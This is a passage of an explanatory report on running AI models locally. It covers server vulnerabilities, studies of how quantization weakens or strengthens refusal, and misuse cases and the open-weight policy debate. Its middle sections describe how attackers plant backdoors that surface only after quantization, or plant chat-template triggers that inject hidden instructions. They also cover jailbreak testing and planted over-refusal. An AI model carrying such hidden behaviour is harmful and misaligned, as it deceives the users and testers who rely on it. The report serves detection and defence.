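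Hartmann thinks a hostile Wi-Fi network could be enough for this. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) gives the example of changing a setting so that Ollama fetches updates from an unencrypted server, which would require some access to the victim's machine first. So the risk to someone on hotel Wi-Fi was real but perhaps smaller than Hartmann suggests.

The firm Striga reported both flaws on 27 January 2026, and they became public on 29 April without a fix. Ollama's developers added a fix to the code on 11 May. Versions 0.12.10 through 0.23.2 remained vulnerable. In the meantime, Hartmann advised Windows users to turn off automatic downloads, which would normally bring them security fixes.

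llama.cpp had a serious flaw of its own in November 2026. It affected an optional component that spreads a model across several computers, and let an attacker without a password crash an exposed server or run code on it. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The developers released the fix, build b12658, on 24 November, two days before the security firm VulnCheck disclosed the flaw. Someone who runs a model on a single laptop has no need for this component.

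### Who has to protect the server

Local servers have no provider to maintain them, so their owners have to install fixes and keep strangers away from the port, and no single measure covers every risk.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Listen only at 127.0.0.1 | Direct connections from other machines | Tunnels, and flaws in the updater |
| In Docker, publish the port as `127.0.0.1:11434:11434` | Accidental exposure through Docker | Access from the same local network, in Docker versions before 28.0.0 |
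| Use a private network, or a proxy that requires a login | Use by strangers, while colleagues can still connect | Misuse by anyone who has a login |
| Limit outgoing connections | Loading models from unknown addresses, and sending leaked memory out | Free use of the models already there |
| Turn off Ollama's cloud features | Use of the owner's cloud account | Use of the local models |
| Install updates | Flaws the developers have fixed | Flaws they have not |

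Where Ollama downloads updates automatically, the user still has to restart the program to apply them. Linux users have to install updates by hand, and Docker users have to replace the container. A forgotten test server may get no updates at all. Some of the markers that Rapid7 found in November had been there since June.

An owner can check whether a server is exposed by requesting its list of models from a different network, such as a phone's mobile connection. If the server replies, it is reachable from the internet. KIberblick warns that getting no reply does not prove the server is safe, because it may still be reachable through another port or a tunnel.

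Outsiders can do little to help an owner who never checks whether their server is reachable from the internet. SentinelLABS points out that a cloud company can shut down a customer's server, but that nobody has similar control over a home computer.

If the list contains a model nobody recognises, Rapid7 advises treating the whole server as compromised. KIberblick recommends disconnecting it, saving the logs, changing every password and key it held, and reinstalling the system from scratch. If patients' data may have leaked, a hospital in the EU generally has 72 hours from learning of the breach to report it to the data protection regulator.

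## How compressed copies differ from the tested model

A model may behave differently from the one its developer tested, even on a laptop that no stranger can reach. Developers usually test and publish a model at full precision, with 16 bits per weight. Most phones and laptops run a quantized copy with about 4 bits per weight, often made by someone with no connection to the developer. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 and noted that users depend heavily on volunteers to produce them.

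Most models lose little accuracy when their weights are rounded, but a copy that answers questions well may not refuse the same requests as the original. This matters to a company that puts a quantized model into an app for its customers and relies on the developer's safety tests. It hardly matters to a patient who wants a letter summarized, and anyone who wants a model without refusals can remove them deliberately.

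### Copies that kept their quality but refused less

Many teams check a quantized model's quality first and test its safety later, if at all. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, June 2026) examined whether quality checks can stand in for safety tests. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format, made from six models with up to about 7 billion weights. Six combinations were baselines, and the rest were GGUF copies at various sizes and 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods that produce 4-bit weights.

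In ten copies, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by more than 10 percentage points, while the quality score changed by no more than about 2 points.

| Model | Format | Change in quality score | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
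| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

This list includes seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. The other three entries are GGUF files that use only two or three bits for most weights. None of the six Q4_K_M copies is on the list, and refusal changed by at most 2.7 points in any of them, based on a language model's judgments of the replies.

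The quality score in the table is BERTScore, which gave small models higher scores for copying in the Galaxy phone tests. Compression is unlikely to have made a model 8 points better, so the rises probably come from how BERTScore works. That weakens the claim that quality held up, but a team that relied on such a score would still have approved these copies.

The measured size of the fall also depends on how refusals are counted. By the judge's labels, the largest changes were 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ, somewhat less than the table shows. For one Q4_K_M copy of Mistral 7B, the refusal rate based on the judge's labels differed by 65 points from the rate based on a simple search for refusal phrases. Kadadekar had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies, and all ten copies stayed on the list, but no human checked the labels.

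### Two copies that changed in opposite directions

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) looked more closely at three models with 3 to 4 billion weights, giving each original and its copies the same prompts and comparing the replies in pairs.

Individual replies were very unstable. An 8-bit copy is almost identical to the original, yet it reproduced the original's reply word for word on only 7 to 35 per cent of prompts, depending on the model. The judge's verdict on whether the reply was harmful changed on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts. These changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out, so the overall rate of harmful replies moved by about a percentage point at most. A single request that the original refuses and the copy answers is therefore poor evidence that quantization weakened the model. Showing that would require more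 changes towards harmful replies than away from them.

They did lean one way for a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B. Kaya gave it 400 jailbreak prompts, messages written to trick a model into helping with something harmful. The original complied with 45.0 per cent of them and the copy with 34.8 per cent. On 54 prompts only the original complied, and on 13 only the copy did:

shift = (13 − 54) ÷ 400 = −10.3 percentage points

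If quantization had no effect on the rate, each of those 67 prompts would have been equally likely to fall on either side, and the chance of a split this uneven would be about one in two million.

The copy had not become better at recognising harm. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent for the original). Kaya had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

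Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction on a different test. For each of 562 harmful requests, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. These tokens came from a version of the same model with its refusals removed. The original produced harmful content 18.0 per cent of the time and the 4-bit copy 24.2 per cent.

Kaya also read a sample of these replies without knowing which model had written them, and estimated a rise of 19.4 points, with a margin of error from 6 to 33. The replies stopped after 128 tokens. Kaya counted replies that had clearly begun to provide harmful content as well as those that contained it, while the judge tended to look for the content itself. Both sets of labels show a rise, but its size is very uncertain, and Kaya was the only human reader. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change on either main test.

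### Whether the rounding errors themselves are responsible

Kaya then asked why the two models changed. Any disturbance of this size might make Qwen2.5-3B less likely to refuse and Llama more likely, or the result might depend on exactly how much each weight changed and in which direction.

To find out, Kaya disturbed the original weights by the same amount in other ways. If *W* is the original weights and *E* is the rounding errors, the quantized copy is *W* + *E*. Kaya made a mirror-image copy, *W* − *E*, by reversing the errors. For example, if rounding turns a weight of 0.06 into 0.05, the mirror-image copy uses 0.07. In other copies, Kaya shuffled the errors among nearby weights or replaced them with random noise of equal overall size. Kaya also halved and doubled the real errors.

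The table shows how far each version moved harmful compliance from the original's rate, in percentage points.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six shuffled or random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

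On average, the shuffled and random versions barely changed, whereas they would have shifted if each model had a general tendency to change in one direction. Reversing the errors reversed the estimated effect, and larger errors of the same pattern had larger effects. These results are good evidence that the particular rounding errors matter, not only their size.

The evidence is less clear for Llama. Neither mirror-image result was statistically significant by itself, and the six randomly shuffled versions ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, so one came fairly close to the real copy. A disturbance of this size can evidently shift refusal in either direction, and six examples give only a rough idea of how often it does.

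A common quality check would have missed the change. Developers often compare the probability a quantized model assigns to reference text with the original model's. When Llama had half the real quantization error, this measure barely changed, but compliance had already dropped by 5.8 points.

The number of bits did not predict the result either. In llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format, which averages 5 bits per weight, harmful compliance did not change significantly in either model (−1.2 points for Qwen2.5-3B and +2.5 for Llama). Another copy of Qwen2.5-3B, made with tools for Apple's MLX, also averaged 5 bits per weight, but its harmful compliance rose by 4.1 points.

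### Why the studies disagree

Kadadekar and Kaya both tested AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama 3.2 3B, and their results seem to conflict. Kadadekar's copies had refusal rates on harmful requests 21 to 23 points lower than the original model's. Kaya's AWQ copy complied with jailbreak prompts about as often as the original, and the GPTQ copy's compliance rate was 5.2 points lower.

Kadadekar and Kaya used different software to make their AWQ copies, so the copies had different weights despite sharing a label. If the exact compression errors matter, two AWQ copies of one model can behave differently. But the software may not explain the whole gap between their results, because Kadadekar measured refusal mainly with plain harmful requests, while Kaya used jailbreak prompts that disguised the harmful requests. To separate the two causes, someone would have to run both sets of prompts on both sets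 of copies.

Neither Kadadekar, who tested six models, nor Kaya, who tested two, found a large change in refusal with Q4_K_M, llama.cpp's default format. That makes it a reasonable default, although one of the six copies still failed Kadadekar's full set of checks. Kaya made the Q4_K_M files without the sample text that some publishers use to decide which weights to protect, so those publishers' files could behave differently. Neither study tested a model with more than about 7 billion weights.

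Other recent results are also mixed. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found that a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B complied with 19.0 per cent of unsafe requests, up from 14.7 per cent, while an AWQ copy complied with only 11.0 per cent. Kaya measured a similar rise of 3.8 points in a 4-bit Qwen3-4B on the same requests. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, compliance appeared to rise from 57 to 78 per cent, but 42 per cent of the copy's replies were repetitive nonsense, some of which the judge probably counted as compliance.

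Agnihotri and colleagues also searched for a string of text that would make the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B answer requests the original refuses. The gap between the two models grew from 8.2 to 13.6 points, mostly because the original refused more often. With the string, the share of the copy's replies with no typical refusal phrase rose from 46 to 80 per cent, but the share judged to comply with the harmful request rose only from 44 to 46 per cent. The string mainly made refusal phrases less common, so this is weak evidence of a new way to get harmful help from quantized models.

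An October 2026 comparison suggests that the effect of quantization on a model's resistance to attack depends on the model's size. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MOMAT*, attacked Llama 2 before and after quantization, using two sets of harmful requests. Quantization raised the attack success rate by 4.4 and 3.0 percentage points for the model with 7 billion weights, but lowered it by 0.7 and 2.0 points for the one with 13 billion. Li and colleagues conclude that small models have less spare capacity to absorb the errors quantization introduces.

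Size may well matter, but comparing two sizes of one model from 2023 adds little evidence that it does. The differences are no larger than some of those Kaya's random versions produced, and the researchers, who are promoting a defence for quantized models, report no significance tests. They also give two figures for the 7-billion-weight model's success rate on one set after quantization, 32.5 per cent and 28.1 per cent. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier studies and describes the results for models quantized after training as inconclusive.

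### Repairing a quantized model

A team that finds a weakened copy can choose another format or try to repair the one it has. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair method that collects answers to the same prompts from the original model and the copy, then trains the copy to prefer the original's answers to its own.

To avoid damaging the model's other abilities, the method changes only the weights that seem most important for safety. It scores each weight by

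importance = |weight × gradient|

where the gradient measures how much a small change in the weight would affect the model's error on the training prompts. By default it updates the top 60 per cent.

Attacks succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time on the original Llama 2 7B and 42.3 per cent of the time on a 4-bit copy made with QLoRA, a method that adds some training to quantization. The repair lowered the copy's rate to 2.4 per cent. Training without restricting the weights made the copy equally resistant to attack but took 3.8 hours of graphics-processor time, compared with 1.2 for the repair.

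QLoRA's poor result may come partly from the extra training, because even harmless training data can weaken refusal. AWQ is a fairer test of rounding alone. Chen and colleagues tested it with several settings for choosing the next token. In one setting, attacks succeeded 25.1 per cent of the time on the original, 42.4 per cent on the AWQ copy and 25.0 per cent on a repaired copy. The repair involved no training, but it used more memory because it kept the important weights at 16 bits. If it kept 60 per cent of all weights at 16 bits, the average would be about 11 bits per weight, and much of the benefit of compression would be lost.

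The person who makes a copy can also weaken its resistance to attacks by using harmful sample text. AQLM, another quantization method, adjusts the model to fit the sample text. Attacks on the 4-bit copy succeeded 18.5 per cent of the time when that text was ordinary conversations and 77.4 per cent when it was ten harmful examples.

*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that training a model further for a particular job can make it stop refusing harmful requests. In a well-trained model, harmful and harmless prompts produce clearly different patterns of internal values, and further training blurs the difference. Q-realign chooses quantization settings that separate the patterns again while keeping those for harmless prompts close to what they were.

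The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on data that was one-tenth harmful. The model then gave harmful answers to 44.2 per cent of test prompts, and Q-realign cut this to 8.7 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy. The repair took about 40 minutes on a gaming graphics card. But Tan and colleagues used 8 bits per weight in their main tests, so the result is weak evidence for how well the repair works on 4-bit copies. Neither team reports results for GGUF files, and someone who repairs a model for llama.cpp would have to convert it and test it again.

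### Models that misbehave only after quantization

The changes described so far are accidental, but *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could also plan them. The attacker publishes a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once quantized, and an honest volunteer quantizes it without knowing this.

This is possible because many different weights round to the same number. If the available values are 0.05 apart, every weight between 0.025 and 0.075 becomes 0.05. The attacker trains a model to misbehave, then trains it to behave well while keeping each weight within a range that should still round to the same value as before. The full-precision model loses the bad behaviour, but quantization brings most of it back.

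GGUF formats make this harder because the software chooses the spacing for a whole group of weights at once, so the attacker can't calculate the exact ranges. Egashira and colleagues found that estimated ranges were good enough. They tested three kinds of bad behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B: writing insecure code, mentioning McDonald's in unrelated answers, and refusing harmless requests. The table gives the results for models aimed at the Q4_K_M format.

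| Measure | Untouched original | Altered model, full precision | Altered model, Q4_K_M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code without detected security flaws | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Replies that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

The researchers also targeted nine GGUF formats at once. The largest gaps between a full-precision model and one of its quantized copies were 88.7 points for insecure code, 85.0 for the brand name and 30.1 for refusals.

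At full precision, the altered model wrote safer code than the untouched one, so a developer comparing the two would probably have preferred it. Its general knowledge scores fell by only about a point in the Q4_K_M copy, so they would not have revealed the alteration either. In another experiment, every jailbreak attempt on an altered Llama 3.2 3B failed at full precision, but 75 per cent succeeded on the Q4_K_M copy.

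Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing can disrupt the attack, because some weights then round to different values. The right amount has to be found by trial for each model. Llama 3.1 8B needed a tenth as much noise as Qwen2.5-3B, and the larger amount noticeably damaged Llama.

This attack requires control over the model's training, so it is a poor way to tamper with a copy of Google's or Meta's own release. The risk is greater with the many altered versions that less well-known people publish, such as models trained to summarize medical text or write code.

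### Altered chat templates

An attacker can also change the chat template in the GGUF file without altering the weights. Templates can contain conditions, which developers need for features such as tool calling. Fogel and colleagues added a condition that checks the user's latest message for a chosen phrase. If the phrase is there, the template inserts hidden instructions at the start of the prompt, before any the owner has written. Otherwise the template works normally.

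For example, when a prompt contains "summarise this medical letter", a template could add an instruction to leave out any mention of side effects. The patient would never see the instruction, and the file would pass every test that did not use that phrase.

The researchers tested 18 models in four inference engines. When the phrase appeared, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 to 15 per cent, and the models included a web address of the attacker's choice more than 80 per cent of the time. Without the phrase, accuracy did not measurably change. The altered files passed all of Hugging Face's automated security scans. Filters on the user's input don't help, because the hidden text comes from the template.

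The attack works because the model follows instructions well, so a patch to the runtime could not easily remove it. But the template is readable text, and the change took fewer than ten lines. The GGUF files on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 different templates, so comparing a file's template with known good ones should be practical.

### What hashes, signatures and trusted publishers prove

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Google publishes hashes for the programs in its private cloud service, for example. If the hash of a download matches the one its publisher lists, the user has the same file as the publisher. A digital signature also shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved the file. Neither shows how the publisher made the file or how the model behaves.

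| Problem | Would a matching hash or valid signature reveal it? | Would tests on the quantized file reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaced the file after publication | Yes, if the hash list or key is genuine | Possibly |
| The publisher altered the chat template | No | Only if a test contains the trigger phrase |
| Rounding changed how often the model refuses | No | Yes, with enough prompts |
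| The original weights hide behaviour that quantization brings back | No | Yes, if the tests cover that behaviour |

SLSA, a standard for ordinary software, lets publishers provide cryptographic evidence of how a program was built and from what. Fogel and colleagues found no equivalent for chat templates in open-weight models. Users tend to rely instead on download counts, which show only how popular a file is.

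A trusted publisher reduces some of these risks. If the model's developer supplies the GGUF file, no unknown volunteer has had a chance to alter the template. A company can achieve much the same by downloading the developer's original weights and quantizing them itself. It still has to trust the developer, because the attack that Egashira and colleagues describe works even when the person who makes the copy is honest and does everything correctly. The company's copy can also refuse more or fewer requests than the original.

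### Checks on the file that will run

Someone who deploys a quantized model can first record the file's hash, the runtime version and its settings, so that later test results refer to a known file and setup. They can then extract the chat template and compare it with the developer's. Any condition triggered by particular words in the user's message needs an explanation. llama.cpp also lets the deployer replace the file's template with one from a trusted source.

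The most important test is to give the original and the copy the same prompts. These should include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, since a copy can become too cautious as well as too compliant. The deployer counts the prompts on which only one of the two complied and checks whether it was usually the same one, as Kaya did. An 8-bit copy is a useful comparison because it shows how many verdicts change by chance.

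The test needs a few hundred prompts. Kaya's 400 gave a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. With 50 prompts the margin would be about 11 points, too wide to detect most of the changes in Kaya's study. If the original model doesn't fit on the phone or laptop that will run the copy, a larger machine can produce its replies. Kaya did the whole study on one Apple computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

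A person should read some of the replies, especially those where the models differ. Automatic judges can fail to detect harm in a reply that stops early, and they can classify nonsense as compliance. To detect nonsense, Agnihotri and colleagues divided each reply into overlapping three-word sequences and flagged it if more than 30 per cent were repeats.

Kadadekar proposes a first screen that takes less work for teams with many copies to check. In copies that had lost refusals, the remaining refusals tended to be longer and to begin in more varied ways. A score based on these changes flagged all ten copies in the table above and cleared 23 of the other 35. Kadadekar set the score using these same copies, so another team would have to adjust it to its own models. Looking inside the models was less useful, because the internal pattern linked to refusal was almost unchanged in every AWQ and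 GPTQ copy tested, including those that had stopped refusing.

The tests should also cover the job the model will do. A company that uses it for programming should scan the code the quantized copy writes for security flaws, because a tampered model may refuse harmful requests as it should and still write insecure code. A hospital that uses it for summaries should check whether the copy leaves out drugs or doses that the original includes.

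If the device has enough memory, an 8-bit copy is the safer choice. Kaya found no significant change in any 8-bit copy, and the largest change Kadadekar found in one was 2.6 points. But Chen and colleagues found weaker refusals in 8-bit AWQ copies, so 8-bit copies need testing too. The deployer has to repeat the tests whenever the model file, the template or the runtime changes, because no hosted provider does this for them.

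## Misuse and oversight when no provider sees the use

A company that deploys a local model can test its own copy but cannot see how other people use theirs. Most of the industry's misuse controls depend on a hosted provider having access to every customer's requests.

### What happens to each control

Anthropic has published a detailed report on how it uses this access. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated checks and human investigators had identified them.

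When a provider bans someone for misuse, the ban lasts only until the person opens another account, but it slows them down and may interrupt an attack. A local model has no account to close, so the nearest equivalent is for the police to seize the computer.

Providers also look for patterns across many requests, because a single request can seem harmless. The highest-risk group in Anthropic's study broke into government systems in several countries. It used 30 hacking techniques, fewer than some of the low-risk accounts, but its software set it apart by letting Claude carry out successive stages of an attack without human help. An investigator has to see a long series of requests to notice that. If the model runs on the attacker's own machine, the victim's security team sees only the activity that reaches its network.

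Rate limits restrict how much work a customer can get from a hosted model, while on a private machine the only limit is the hardware. A laptop generating 26 tokens a second, the speed Willison measured, could produce about 2.2 million tokens a day, enough for about 7,500 phishing emails of 300 tokens each. Hardware limits automated hacking more seriously, because hacking requires a more capable model that must process a lot of text.

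Providers' threat reports would also have no local equivalent. Guru and colleagues found that 69 per cent of the banned accounts had used Claude to develop malware or other attack tools, and 6.5 per cent had used it to move through a network they had already entered. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent between the two halves of the year, though better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic shares technical details of such attacks with governments and other companies. Nobody can compile similar figures on the misuse of models run with llama.cpp. Much of the published evidence on AI misuse comes from companies that monitor hosted models, so a shortage of reported local cases is weak evidence that local misuse is rare.

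When an attack is discovered, a provider can search its logs for the account behind it. Without those logs, investigators need the attacker's device, traces on the victim's network or a mistake by the attacker.

A provider can withdraw a dangerous model or block particular requests. On its most capable models, Anthropic automatically blocks requests for ransomware or mass data theft. The developer of an open-weight model can delete it from Hugging Face, but cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the model's safety training.

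### PromptLock

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, a type of malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. ESET named it PromptLock. The samples came from VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking.

The PromptLock malware used Ollama to send requests to gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the model wrote short scripts, which the malware ran on the infected machine. The scripts could search for files, copy them to the attacker and encrypt them. No hosted provider would have seen the requests or been able to refuse them.

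Two days after the announcement, ESET learned that PromptLock was a research prototype. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* reports that Md Raz, a doctoral candidate, and colleagues built it to show that language models could carry out a complete attack. Nobody has reported a victim. ESET's researchers agreed that it was a proof of concept but, according to Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025), still called it the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

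The design would also have been awkward to use. SecurityWeek judged that typical networks were unlikely to meet its requirements, which included a running copy of Ollama. The model takes up about 12 gigabytes, so a criminal could hardly install it on an office computer unnoticed. The malware could instead contact a model on the criminal's own server, but defenders might then spot and block the connection. PromptLock therefore shows that malware can use a local model, but gives little evidence about whether criminals would want to use one.

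### Hacking cases from 2026

The clearest evidence of hackers running local models comes from Genians, a South Korean security company. It spent months examining logs from a server that it links to Kimsuky, a North Korean state hacking group. In 2026 it reported that the group had installed Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs for running local models. The group had also started Ollama at least once, because the program had created the key files that it generates on first launch.

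Genians also found a database from GPT4All's feature for asking questions about a collection of documents. Genians warned that the group could use this feature to search stolen files, but did not show that the group had done so. The same server held tutorials, speech recognition software and components for building AI agents. Genians did not connect the local models to any particular attack, and concluded that the group was still learning.

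Kimsuky also used hosted services. The group's server logs show someone translating a question about Microsoft's antivirus software into English and pasting it into ChatGPT. OpenAI could in principle have seen that question, but Genians learned about the local models only because it had access to the logs.

South Korea also had the year's most damaging case involving open-weight models. By mid-October, regulators had linked suspected AI-driven attacks to 16 financial firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The security company CrowdStrike found that an attacker had used ARTEX, an open-source hacking agent, mainly with a DeepSeek model. The attacker also used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and xAI's Grok (Coker, 2026, *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*).

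But there is no public evidence that any of these models ran on the attacker's own hardware. According to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), ARTEX connects to external models, and the attacker asked Anthropic's Claude where criminals usually sell Korean data. At least part of the campaign therefore went through hosted services, whose monitoring did not prevent the harm.

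CrowdStrike traced the activity through folders that the attacker had left open to the internet. The folders included records of conversations with the AI tools, but even these did not establish who was responsible. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the user first entered a birth date that would make them 19 and later gave their age as 26.

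Some criminals want a model that nobody monitors. A service called Xanthorox advertised itself as a "privacy preserving self-hosted AI" for writing malware and phishing emails, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that Google found it ran on Gemini and other commercial products. Its operators may have found hosted models more capable or cheaper to run. Google shuts down accounts that it connects to such activity, which it could not have done if Xanthorox had been self-hosted as advertised.

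### Locally generated abuse images

The strongest evidence of harm from local models concerns images rather than text. Image generators also come as downloadable weights, and many run on a gaming computer. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that people have already trained several open-weight image models to produce illegal content.

In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and helps remove child sexual abuse material, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. The foundation warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and make images offline, where nobody could detect them. In January 2026 it reported finding 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos during 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

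These figures count only what people shared, so they miss anything an offender made but did not share. They also do not show how many of the images and videos came from local models, since people have misused hosted generators too. But the foundation found that the forum's members widely used open-source tools, so the evidence of local misuse is much stronger here than it is for hacking.

Offenders can still be detected when they share such material. In May 2024, US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, to make thousands of abuse images. They alleged that he had sent some to a 15-year-old boy on Instagram, and that Instagram's report led investigators to him. Instagram would have had nothing to report if he had kept the images to himself.

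### The dispute over open weights

People who want limits on open-weight models stress that a developer cannot recall weights after publishing them. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, as summarised by Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, makes the same point and adds that users can remove safeguards more easily and that monitoring is harder.

A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China makes this argument more urgently about Chinese models. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, warn that a company can download a model, adapt and rename it, and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They compare this with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later had to spend billions of dollars removing from American telephone networks.

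This hidden use can be ordinary business. According to the report, Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid the developers, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely companies use these models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) also reports that the committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

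That weakens the comparison with Huawei. A model file on an American server does not need a connection to its developer, and a company can replace it without sending engineers to thousands of phone masts. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, which is expensive but much less so than rebuilding a network. A model could still have hidden behaviour from its training, and the chairmen are right that ordinary tests may miss it.

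In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete hacking attacks at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee concludes that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in such areas.

A five-month delay is not very different from a six-month one, however. The more important change is that an open-weight model has reached the level of capability at which an American company restricted access to its own model. While Anthropic controlled access to Mythos Preview, it could let selected organisations use the model to find and fix their weaknesses. Anyone who has not fixed theirs by the time a comparable open-weight model appears loses the protection of restricted access, and nobody can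 restore it by withdrawing the open-weight model.

Supporters of open weights answer that these models also protect people by keeping sensitive data on the device. The 2026 safety report accepts this and adds that open weights help people adapt models to languages that large developers neglect. Researchers can also examine the weights. Kaya's experiments on how compression affects refusal, for example, would have been impossible through a hosted service.

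Users also benefit from a model that nobody can withdraw, because local copies keep working when a provider goes bankrupt, raises its prices or cuts off users abroad, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

Another argument for openness is that a local model adds little danger if criminals can already get better help elsewhere. The Korean attacks fit this, since the attacker used several hosted models. The argument is most convincing for models that run on phones and laptops, which can trail hosted ones by a year or more on some tests. It is less convincing for abuse imagery, because an older image model can be good enough for an offender, and a better hosted one may refuse to make the images.

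Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, writes that the named companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the chairmen's report. Much of the opposition to restrictions came earlier. In July, Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* described Silicon Valley as overwhelmingly against proposals to ban or severely limit open models, and argued that such laws could stop American companies from catching up with China. The chairmen want American developers to offer models that companies can download and adapt. They therefore object mainly to who makes the models, and an American replacement would be just as hard to monitor or recall.

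The two sides often have different models in mind. Most of the privacy benefit to individuals comes from models small enough to run on their own devices, while most of the hacking risk comes from much larger models that need servers. The division isn't strict, because hospitals and companies with their own servers can gain privacy from large models too. Still, it seems reasonable to require much more testing before releasing a model like Zhipu's than before releasing one that fits on a phone. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* also rejects a simple choice between open and closed models.

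### Measures that do not depend on a provider

Governments and companies have several other ways to reduce misuse. The table shows whether each still works when the model runs offline and whether it requires inspecting private prompts.

| Measure | Works offline? | Inspects private prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Yes, because it happens before the download | No |
| Filtering training data | Yes, because it changes the weights | No |
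| Duties on model hubs | Only up to the download | No |
| Safeguards in apps and operating systems | Yes, while the owner leaves them on | Usually, though software on the device can do it |
| Voluntary incident reporting | Yes, if somebody notices the harm | No |

Testing is most useful while the developer can still decide not to publish the model. Testers have to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, so they need to measure what the model can do without them. The law can hinder testing for abuse images, because creating them is a crime even for a tester. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved organisations check whether models can produce such images.

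Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Removing knowledge after training is less reliable, and Help Net Security notes that a little further training can often restore it. In August 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute reported that models trained without certain texts about biological threats strongly resisted later attempts to teach them this material. But the models could still use the information if it was in the prompt. Filtering is also less promising against hacking, since much of the knowledge involved is ordinary programming.

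A model hub such as Hugging Face can remove models made for abuse, slow the spread of new ones and keep download records for investigators. These measures would probably deter casual offenders more than determined ones, who can pass files directly to one another. According to American Action Forum, people have published more than 113,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone on Hugging Face. A hub could not test that many models thoroughly, but it could act on complaints and look for models whose descriptions advertise illegal uses.

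An app can check prompts and replies on the device and warn the user or block an answer. This protects a child using a family tablet, but an adult with a laptop can install llama.cpp instead. Checks built into the operating system are harder to avoid, especially on a phone that restricts which apps people can install. A filter that only blocks replies reveals nothing to outsiders, but one that reports the user raises the same privacy objections as Apple's abandoned photo scanner.

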